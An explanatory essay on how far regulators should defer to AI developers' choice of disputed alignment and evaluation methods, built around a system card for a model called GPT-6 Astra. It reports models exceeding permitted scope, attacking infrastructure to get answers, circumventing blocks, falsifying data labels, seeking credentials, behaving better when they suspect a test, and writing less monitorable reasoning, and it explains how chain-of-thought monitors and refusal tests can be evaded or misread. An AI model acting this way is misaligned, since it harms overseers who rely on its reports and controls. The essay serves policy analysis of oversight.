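# Regulatory deference to AI developers' choices among disputed alignment and evaluation methods

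## What it means for a regulator to defer to a developer

A regulator defers to an AI developer when it accepts the developer's choice even though it might have chosen differently. Deference matters because experts disagree about how to make advanced AI models behave as intended and how to check whether they do, but developers still have to pick a method. A regulator can accept the developer's choice, ask for reasons, have someone check it, or impose a different method.

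Suppose a company has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It has also trained the model to refuse such requests, and it needs to find out how well the refusals hold up. One test runs 300 recorded attack prompts, each a known trick for getting past refusals, and counts how many work. Another gives a team of skilled people two weeks to break the model however they can. The automated test is easy to repeat and to compare across models, whereas a human team's result depends a good deal on who is in the team. But real attackers adapt, which a fixed list of prompts can't reproduce. The company picks the automated test, finds that none of the 300 prompts works, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The decision then goes to a regulator whose own scientists would have chosen the human team.

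The company here is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as the top tier of "foundation models", which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then run many different applications. Training the model to refuse is an alignment method, a way of shaping a model so that it does what its developers intend. The refusals are also a safeguard, as are filters on a model's answers and monitoring of its users. The 300-prompt run is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with its safeguards on. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything the model can do during the test, because weak elicitation makes any model look safer than it is.

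Both tests are disputed methods, meaning that informed experts disagree about whether they are valid or adequate. The disagreement has a real basis. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, and that current evaluations do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release. In one of its examples, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A fixed list of prompts compiled before anyone thought of that trick would have missed this weakness.

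### Five degrees of deference

The regulator in the example has roughly five possible responses, which run from no deference on method to complete deference.

The regulator can write a prescriptive rule that names the method. If the rule required two weeks of testing by a human team, the company's clean result on the 300 prompts would not satisfy it. To write such a rule, the regulator has to know which test is better, even though experts disagree about this, and it has to keep the rule up to date.

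A softer version lists the human team as the expected test but lets the company justify an alternative. The company may keep its prompts if it can show that they meet the same objective, such as finding the attacks that a determined person would find. The company bears the burden of proof, and much of the argument is then about what "the same objective" means. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach.

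The regulator can also start without a preferred method and review the developer's reasons. The developer would have to explain why it chose the list, what the list leaves out, and why the omissions don't matter for this release. The fullest form of this explanation is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the reasons are good, the regulator accepts the test even if its own scientists would not have picked it.

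Further along, the law requires only that the developer publish a method and follow it. The company writes a safety framework, which states how it assesses and handles severe risks, and the regulator checks that the company follows it. This is a light form of management-based regulation, in which companies plan, carry out and document their own risk controls. California's law on frontier developers comes close to it. A company that promised to use the human team but quietly ran the 300 prompts instead has broken the law, while one that promised the prompts and ran them has complied, even if the two released equally dangerous models.

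Finally, the regulator can decline to review the developer's choice. This is deference only in a loose sense, because no official has judged anything, but the release goes ahead as it would after an approval.

This ordering reflects who chooses the method, not how safe the result is. A rule that required every company to use the 300-prompt test would involve no deference, but it might protect the public less than a careful review of each company's reasons.

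### Method, fact and acceptable risk

The company's conclusion that its model is safe to release rests on three claims: that the 300 prompts are a sound way to measure the refusals, that none of the prompts worked, and that this result is good enough. A regulator can defer on any one of these claims without deferring on the others.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss 2026), a paper on certifying AI systems statistically, uses a standard exact bound. If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, then at confidence level $1-\alpha$ its true failure rate is at most $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. For 300 trials and 95% confidence, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/300}$, or just under 1%. So if a system withstands 300 test attacks, the result supports the claim that at most about one attack in a hundred succeeds, provided that real attacks resemble the tested ones. The system passes if the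 bound is no higher than some threshold $\tau$.

Accepting the company's method doesn't commit the regulator to the company's view of acceptable risk, because the data don't determine $\tau$. If people try 10,000 such attacks a year, a 1% failure rate lets 100 through. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad one successful attack would be and on what the public gains from the model. The regulator could accept the test and the count and still set $\tau$ at 0.1%, in which case the company would need about 3,000 clean trials.

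Older safety-critical industries separate the question of how large a risk is from the question of whether it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and severity of a harm, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria fixed beforehand. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

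A limit of this kind can make it easier for a regulator to leave the choice of method to the company. In the simplest arrangement that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the company may choose freely among safety measures as long as it brings the estimated risk under the limit before it proceeds. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit, because doing so means deciding how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to settle those questions for everyone else, yet companies settle them implicitly with each release. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, argues more bluntly that neither engineers nor self-certification can set the acceptable failure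 rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet taken the regulatory action needed to set it.

In practice the three questions affect one another. Choosing a method includes choosing which cases to test, and this can change the finding even if the product stays the same. In deVadoss's notation, a system that fails at rate $p_c$ in context $c$ has an overall failure rate of $\sum_c q_c p_c$, where $q_c$ is the share of cases from that context. Suppose simple attacks succeed one time in 1,000 and prolonged attacks succeed one time in 20. If a fifth of real attacks are prolonged, the overall rate is 1.08%. If only a twentieth of the company's test cases are prolonged attacks, the measured rate is about 0.35%, and the model passes a 1% limit even though its real rate is above it. A regulator can penalise companies whose declared mix of cases differs from the traffic it later observes, and deVadoss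 proves that this limits how much failure a company can hide. Outside special cases, though, no finite penalty makes an exactly truthful declaration the company's most profitable choice. The paper's numerical studies all use synthetic data, but the formula above is enough to show the incentive to misstate the mix.

Pass marks cause a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds don't directly state how likely or severe a harm may be. A regulator that accepts a developer's test may well also accept its pass mark. Developers also judge added risk against different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can rise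 substantially without any single decision looking unreasonable.

Sometimes the developer's choice of method even determines what is tested. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to appropriate technical tools for evaluating models. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) criticises the Act's treatment of audits for not distinguishing between different meanings of alignment. Auditing for demographic bias requires very different methods from auditing for a model's ability to copy itself, so a duty to audit "alignment" without saying which kind gives officials no principled way to choose between them.

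There is a serious objection to fixing all this with a public risk limit. Koessler and colleagues themselves think that estimates of frontier AI risk are too unreliable to determine decisions mechanically, and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Checking those estimates might require the regulator to make its own. They conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions and help set capability thresholds. These are reasons to avoid a rigid numerical rule, but much weaker reasons to let the developer decide what risk is acceptable, since the developer faces just as much uncertainty.

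### How this differs from courts deferring to agencies

American lawyers know deference mainly as something courts give to government agencies. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an Environmental Protection Agency rule that let states treat a whole plant as one source of pollution. A plant could then modify a piece of equipment without meeting the usual permit conditions, as long as its total emissions didn't rise. The Clean Air Act didn't settle whether "stationary source" could mean a whole plant. The Court held that if Congress had directly addressed the question, its answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one they would not have reached themselves. The Court reasoned that the regulatory scheme was technical, that the agency had considered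 the matter in detail, and that the choice meant reconciling competing policies. It added that judges are not experts in the field and have no constituency, while agencies work under an elected president.

Forty years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron Framework* explains that courts no longer read an ambiguity in a statute as implicitly giving the agency the power to interpret it.

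The end of *Chevron* deference has a limited effect on disputes over tests. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024) stress in *After Chevron* that the doctrine applied only to agencies' readings of ambiguous law. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Loper Bright* that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 still calls for deferential review of agencies' policymaking and factfinding. Whether 300 prompts are enough for a test is largely a question of fact and policy.

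The case for trusting a developer as courts trusted agencies under *Chevron* rests on expertise, which the developer often has more of than the regulator. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. But Congress has delegated no policymaking power to the developer, and no elected official answers for its choices. The developer also has a product to sell. If it delays a release for more testing, it risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while third parties bear many of the harms if the testing was inadequate. Agencies have their own interests too, but they don't lose revenue when a strict test delays a release.

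An older case, *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), fits better. Seven employees of a Texas packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent in or near the company's fire hall, waiting for alarms. The federal official who enforced the wage law thought the waiting time should count as work, except when they were sleeping or eating. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this opinion did not bind judges but could guide them. Its weight depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the matter, how valid the reasoning was, and how consistent it was with earlier and later statements. *Loper Bright* left this approach in place.

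*Skidmore* does not govern how a regulator treats a company, but its questions apply well to a developer. Did the developer try out a human team before it settled on the list? Why should the model's resistance to known tricks be evidence that it would resist unknown ones? Did the company use human attackers on its previous model, and drop them after a bad result? If the developer answers these well, its choice deserves some weight. It probably deserves less than the wage official's view would with equally good answers, because the Court also relied on that official's public duty and broad experience across workplaces. With a developer, the regulator has more reason to ask for evidence that others can check.

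### Deciding before the evidence is in

The regulator also has to choose its degree of deference while the evidence is still poor. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

In the opening example, if the regulator requires the human team and a better test appears next year, every developer must keep paying for the worse one until the rule changes. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. Something similar has already happened to rules that use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need closer control. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model runs, so the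 training figure is now a weaker guide to what a model can do.

If the regulator waits, the model goes on sale with whatever weaknesses the 300 prompts missed, and better pre-release tests may not arrive. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned models to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes a clean test result harder to interpret.

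Deference lets the regulator put off choosing between the two tests, but how much this helps depends on what the regulator learns in the meantime. Reviewing companies' reasons, or requiring them to publish their methods, creates a record that officials and outside researchers can later compare with what the models actually did, whereas accepting a company's choice without review creates none. Bommasani and colleagues start from the fact that experts disagree about how probable severe harms are and that the science of evaluation is immature. They favour policies that generate evidence, including disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful incidents, under the motto "trust but verify". A disclosure rule doesn't by itself stop a release, however, so the public stays exposed to whatever the test missed until someone acts on the disclosures.

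## Alignment and evaluation methods on which experts disagree

How useful a developer's reasons and disclosures are to a regulator depends on why experts disagree. More data would settle some disputes. Others persist because the science is immature and nobody can reliably measure the thing in question. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because people disagree about, for example, whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. Most disputes have more than one of these causes, so a regulator has to separate them before it can judge how far to trust the developer's view.

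OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) involves four such disputes. A system card is a developer's public account of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI published this one on 3 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had broadly released. Throughout the card, OpenAI compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Scoring refusals in a capability test

Developers want to know whether a model could help with dangerous work, but they also train it to refuse such work. When the model refuses a test question, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered.

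Suppose a developer must add stronger safeguards if its model scores 60% or higher on a test of 100 tasks. The model completes 40 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Its score depends on how the tester treats the refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Crosses 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | (40 + 30) / 100 | 70% | Yes |
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% | No |
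| Leave them out | 40 / 70 | 57% | No |

Each rule amounts to a guess about the 30 refused tasks. If the model could have completed a share $p$ of them, then its score without any refusals would be

$$\frac{40+30p}{100}.$$

Counting refusals as successes assumes that $p=1$, and counting them as failures assumes that $p=0$. Leaving them out assumes that the model would do as well on the refused tasks as on those it attempted, so $p=40/70$, or about 0.57. But a model probably refuses the tasks that look most dangerous, and there's no particular reason to expect it to be equally good at those. The model reaches the threshold if $p$ is at least two-thirds, so the dispute over scoring depends on whether $p$ is that high.

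OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its tests for the "High" level of biological capability, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% before refusals and deliberately incomplete answers were counted as successes, and 90.00% after. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, so excluding the 16 would have given about 86%. Of these three scoring methods, only counting refusals as failures would have kept Astra below the threshold. The adjustment also changed Astra's scores on the three other tests for this level, but did not move any of them across the threshold. OpenAI treated Astra as High.

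The same card also includes results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio tested Astra before release and left refusals out of its scores, including the 57.8% it reported on a virology test. Its figures therefore measure a different quantity from OpenAI's adjusted ones.

A developer can often avoid guessing at $p$ by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that evaluators might be able to justify a claim to have drawn out a model's full ability to assist human attackers, but may need access to models without safety training. OpenAI used a helpful-only version for its higher, "Critical" biological threshold, which covers help to experts developing novel threats. The helpful-only version isn't an exact substitute for the ordinary one. It scored 0.35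 against the ordinary version's 0.40 on a test of predicting protein function, and 0.45 against 0.42 on a test of predicting which cells a virus can enter. All four scores were well below the thresholds, so the differences didn't matter in this case.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that OpenAI's scoring rule is a choice between the risk of crediting a model with abilities it lacks and the risk of missing abilities it has. She considers the choice defensible but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical one, and she proposes a public taxonomy of such judgement calls. She is right about any test in which nobody has measured $p$. But once a developer has tested a good helpful-only version, much of the disagreement becomes a question of fact, and it is the developer who has the model needed to answer it.

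The cautious rule also has a drawback, because a new model that refuses more often than its predecessor can get a higher adjusted score even if its abilities haven't changed. For this reason, OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to its safety training. A regulator that wants to track capabilities over time therefore needs the raw score and the number of refusals as well as the adjusted score.

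### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. Developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor can infer from the text what the reasoning model is doing.

To measure it, OpenAI gives Astra tasks where it can independently establish what Astra did. For example, OpenAI might add a hint to a question and check whether the hint changed the answer, or set a coding task and check whether Astra cheated. The monitor then has to determine what Astra did from the chain of thought alone, from Astra's actions alone, or from everything together. The score rewards both catching real cases and clearing innocent ones, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

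Astra did worse than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor was given only the chain of thought, and generally worse when it was given everything. This is mainly because Astra's written reasoning is shorter and less informative, and Astra seems to need it less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that Astra can solve competition maths problems of about 31 minutes half the time without writing any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for Sol. It warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

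OpenAI released Astra anyway. It reasoned that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against misaligned behaviour, and that monitoring is an additional layer. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

There is a reasonable case for this decision. A well-behaved model that writes down little of its reasoning may well be safer than a badly behaved one that writes down all of it. In simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, Astra produced a bad outcome 3.4% of the time and Sol 18.8%. When a warning or an access error blocked them, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Monitors that saw only actions also did better with Astra than with Sol, and OpenAI's tests indicate that such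 monitors would catch many highly destructive actions.

If a model does poorly on a safety research task, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed deliberately, but its reasoning might. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, is usually cited for the view that developers should protect this source of evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) summarizes that paper's argument: monitorability is an excellent tool, but we have it by luck and could lose it. OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions, which supports the claim that monitorability is an excellent tool.

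Other research gives reasons not to rely too heavily on the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation that produced the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which an observer can use to infer the model's behaviour. Astra's reasoning was unfaithful on one set of health questions, where OpenAI's planted change shifted its answers but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. A developer could cite such findings to argue that it is giving up less than it seems. They are also a reason to want more kinds of monitoring before giving up any chain-of-thought monitoring.

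The weakest part of OpenAI's reasoning is that its two protections aren't independent. Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from reading its chain of thought. In a simulation of internal coding work, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol across the same 54,218 tasks. Suppose the monitor catches a share $a$ of Astra's serious misbehaviour and a share $s$ of Sol's. The estimated true numbers are then $34/a$ and $73/s$, and Astra's advantage disappears if

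$$\frac{a}{s}=\frac{34}{73}\approx 0.47.$$

So if the monitor were less than about half as likely to catch misbehavior by Astra as by Sol, Astra would have misbehaved more. OpenAI doesn't report catch rates for these tasks, so an outsider can't rule this out. The tests with warnings and simulated workplaces measure what the model did, so they support the release better than the simulation does.

Part of this dispute is about data, since OpenAI could estimate $a$ and $s$ by planting known misbehaviour in the records of both models and counting how much of it the monitor finds. Part is about immature science, because nobody knows how to show that good behaviour in tests will carry over to every important new situation. The rest is about how much visibility to give up for a better model. Martino Lena uses this release as an example of a question that better science alone won't settle, and she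 seems right about the last part. OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but the card gives no figure for the limit. According to the technology news site The Stack, Carroll, who commented on the release, wrote that it is in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds to avoid a race to the bottom. Even a company with excellent researchers can't set shared bounds on its own.

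### Predicting behaviour in use from behaviour in tests

A test of dangerous capabilities usually replaces the dangerous task with a safer proxy. Barnett and Thiergart argued that a model's failure on the proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If the model could reach the dangerous result by another route, its failure on the proxy shows little. They thought evaluators with enough expertise might justify this assumption for human attackers. They saw no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might use a route that no human would.

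OpenAI tried to narrow the gap between testing and use with the coding simulation. It took records of real tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol produce new ones. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original record and the simulated one and asked which was real. For Astra, the judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulation was fairly realistic by this measure, though OpenAI treats the results as evidence more about internal use than about public use.

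Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Astra did so in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. If Astra behaved better only when it suspected a test, the comparison with Sol would be misleading. OpenAI therefore removed every task in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer before the removal, so suspicion that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement. The check can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down, which is a bigger problem for Astra because it writes less.

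Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, was more pessimistic about its own tests of Astra, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests.

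Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the setting is simulated, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

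So a regulator can't adopt a simple rule such as discounting good results and believing bad ones. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish what the model would have done without that reasoning.

More data would settle part of this dispute. OpenAI now monitors Astra's use of tools after release, so it could report whether the rate of serious flags in internal coding work matched the simulation's forecast. A good match over several models would be evidence that the method works for common misbehaviour that monitors can detect. It would be much weaker evidence about rare situations with very high stakes, where the science is still immature and there may be no earlier cases to compare.

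### Removing bad behaviour or hiding it

When a developer finds a model misbehaving, an obvious response is to collect examples and train against them. The model may then stop misbehaving in all situations, stop only in situations like those in the training, or continue in ways that the graders and monitors don't notice. All three outcomes produce better scores on the developer's existing tests.

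Astra's results give some support to the optimistic view. Earlier OpenAI models had exceeded their permitted limits in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and centred on very difficult hacking problems. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems of this type and placed a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to touch. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but hadn't built training environments to imitate this test, so the effect of those penalties seems to have carried over to a new setting.

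It didn't carry over to every setting. In the UK institute's hacking challenges, Astra went out of bounds in about one run in eight when the instructions didn't mention the internet. In OpenAI's coding simulation, it searched for credentials more often than Sol, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became less common. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

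The pessimistic view is based on how training works. If the developer penalises a model whenever a monitor finds bad intentions in its chain of thought, training can reduce the bad behaviour or only the mention of it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists this pressure from monitors among several possible causes of lost monitorability. Another is that graders see the chain of thought by accident. A third is that the same model produces both the reasoning and the rewarded answer, so training on the answer can also change the reasoning. The paper itself focuses on a further possible cause, rewards that don't properly capture what the developer wants.

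A developer's promise not to train on the chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the text stays informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet during training Astra became better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI is still investigating why, and the change doesn't show that Astra's training hid any bad behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about "machine unlearning," which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Ziosi and colleagues report that current techniques suppress harmful capabilities in most situations but that determined users can restore them. A developer whose tests no longer detect such a capability may then release the model with unjustified confidence.

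*Alignment Pretraining: AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, a 2026 paper, argues that what training text says about AI can push a model towards good or bad behaviour. Its tests use more than 4,000 invented high-stakes scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Like any result based on hypothetical choices, this one needs support from tests of what models actually do.

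Developers can get better evidence about which of the two views is right by building new tests after training. OpenAI did this with a test in which a second model had just blocked one of Astra's commands. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort and Astra in none. A new test guards against a model having learned the answers to an old one, but it can't fully rule out that the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. OpenAI is looking into methods that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Until such methods are dependable, scientists will often be unable to settle whether training removed a behaviour or hid it.

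### How much weight a developer's expertise deserves

In their February 2026 review of frontier AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems and attribute only eight to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. These eight include how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, what such tests show about real-world effects, how to make changes to a model last, and how to steer a system's behaviour reliably. The researchers attribute another 19 to a poor fit with established risk management, and 12 to poor implementation of things on which people broadly agree. For example, they treat inconsistent use of risk criteria across companies as a failure of implementation. The classification rests on the researchers' judgement and the list isn't exhaustive, but a developer that skips a widely accepted step can't defend itself by pointing to disputes about other steps.

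Survey evidence also suggests broad agreement that outsiders should check a developer's work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four types of risk, and 76 replied. Depending on the risk, 62–87% agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, 70–86% said so of risk assessments before release, and 63–83% of outside review of a company's testing procedure. Only 7.9% of the respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the results mostly reflect views from outside the companies that build these models. Respondents also had to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. The questions covered broad measures, not how to score refusals or how much monitorability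 to give up, so experts who agree that someone should review the tests may still disagree deeply about what a good test is.

A developer's expertise deserves the most weight where more data would settle the dispute. OpenAI can test a version of Astra that doesn't refuse, inspect its training records for accidental grading of the chain of thought, and compare forecasts with what happened after release. Few outsiders can do any of this. But the developer's view deserves that weight because of the test results, so the developer must have run the test and shown enough of the data for others to check. If it could easily have measured something but chose to guess, its expertise deserves little weight.

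Where the science is immature, even a developer that knows as much as anyone may not know enough. Its researchers can explain which tests are informative, what the likely failures are, and which alternatives they tried. This deserves some weight when the regulator chooses among imperfect tests, but it doesn't make the best available test a good one. Apollo declined to draw a conclusion from the low rates of misbehaviour it found, which was itself an expert judgement and probably more useful than a confident verdict would have been.

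Expertise carries the least weight in deciding which error is worse, and adding more experts may not help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI-written replies about mental health. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that the differences came from coherent but conflicting clinical philosophies, not careless scoring. Three people are too few to show how common this is. But a larger panel would only give a more precise average of their views, and someone would still have to decide whether to use that average as the standard, which a developer does, knowingly or not, by training on it.

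A regulator can therefore have reason to trust a developer more on some points than on others within the same release. In reviewing Astra, it could accept OpenAI's measurement of how far monitorability fell, since OpenAI has the tools to make that measurement and published a result unfavorable to its product. It could treat the claim that better alignment makes up for the loss as a hypothesis supported by some good evidence. It would have little reason to let OpenAI alone decide how much more monitorability the next model may lose.

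## When leaving the choice to the developer is better than prescribing a method

A regulator that distrusts a developer's choice of method still has to ask whether its own would be better. If it prescribes a poor test, every developer has to use it. If it leaves the choice open, it gets the benefit of the developer's knowledge, but the developer's commercial bias may also affect the choice. Delegating is better when that bias would do less harm than a poor test imposed on everyone.

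### The case for delegation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work they target. A rule can specify the equipment or steps a company must use, limit the harm that results, or require the company to study its own hazards and plan what to do about them. Specifying equipment or steps works if companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, and limiting the harm works if officials can measure it cheaply. Mandatory planning makes most sense where neither condition holds.

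Meat inspection is one example of regulators leaving the choice of method to companies. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could enter and where they can control it, set a limit for each control point, and record whether they stay within it. Each plant chooses its own limits and procedures. It doesn't need advance approval, but inspectors can review its plan and records, and an inadequate plan violates the rules.

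Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, extend the argument to AI. A guardrail keeps a car on a road already mapped. They think AI has too many uses and changes too fast for officials to map the roads. A leash leaves room to move, but someone has to hold it. One of their examples is a rule that bans developers from using data on race. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, and the ban may keep the developer from finding out.

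This argument is more convincing for AI as a whole than for frontier developers. Coglianese and Crum are discussing everything from car brakes to chatbots, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States. Officials could plausibly learn how ten companies work. The pace of change is the harder problem, because a rule that suits all of them now may be outdated for all of them within a year.

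Even supporters of delegation think it needs oversight. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may produce the required plans as a formality, and they want audits to prevent this. They also cite studies in which management-based rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cautioned that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for such strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

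Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies, such as those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than to models above a technical threshold. Many of the risks they describe come from how a company operates. A thief might steal a dangerous algorithm, an insider might sabotage safety systems, or several models might be riskier together than any of them is alone. They compare frontier developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. These risks are a good reason to regulate a company's procedures, but they aren't yet a reason to defer to the company about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and endorse no particular set.

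They also point out a trap for regulators who delegate. If strict duties apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. Coglianese and Lazer give a numerical example of the same problem. A company sees a 10% chance that studying its hazards will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, and a 10% chance that it will reveal a change the regulator will force it to make at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of looking is

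$$0.1\times \$1\text{m}-0.1\times \$2\text{m}=-\$100{,}000,$$

so the company doesn't look, even before it counts the cost of the study. A regulator can therefore let a developer choose how to test for dangerous capabilities, but it shouldn't let the developer choose whether to.

A regulator that lets developers choose their own methods usually has to enforce the plans they write. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but not to carry out the plan, on the theory that many of the changes will save them money. Meat plants have weaker incentives to follow a plan voluntarily, because it's hard to trace an illness back to a particular plant, so the federal rule requires them to both write a plan and follow it. Frontier developers are probably more like meat plants, since outsiders bear much of the harm from a bad release.

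Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that if governments wait for AI risk management to mature as it has in other industries, which took decades, they must either hold up AI development for that long or leave it uncontrolled. He would rather have companies adopt rough safety frameworks now and revise them as they learn, much as they do with their products. Legislators could require broad qualities, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant because companies like these would fill in the details.

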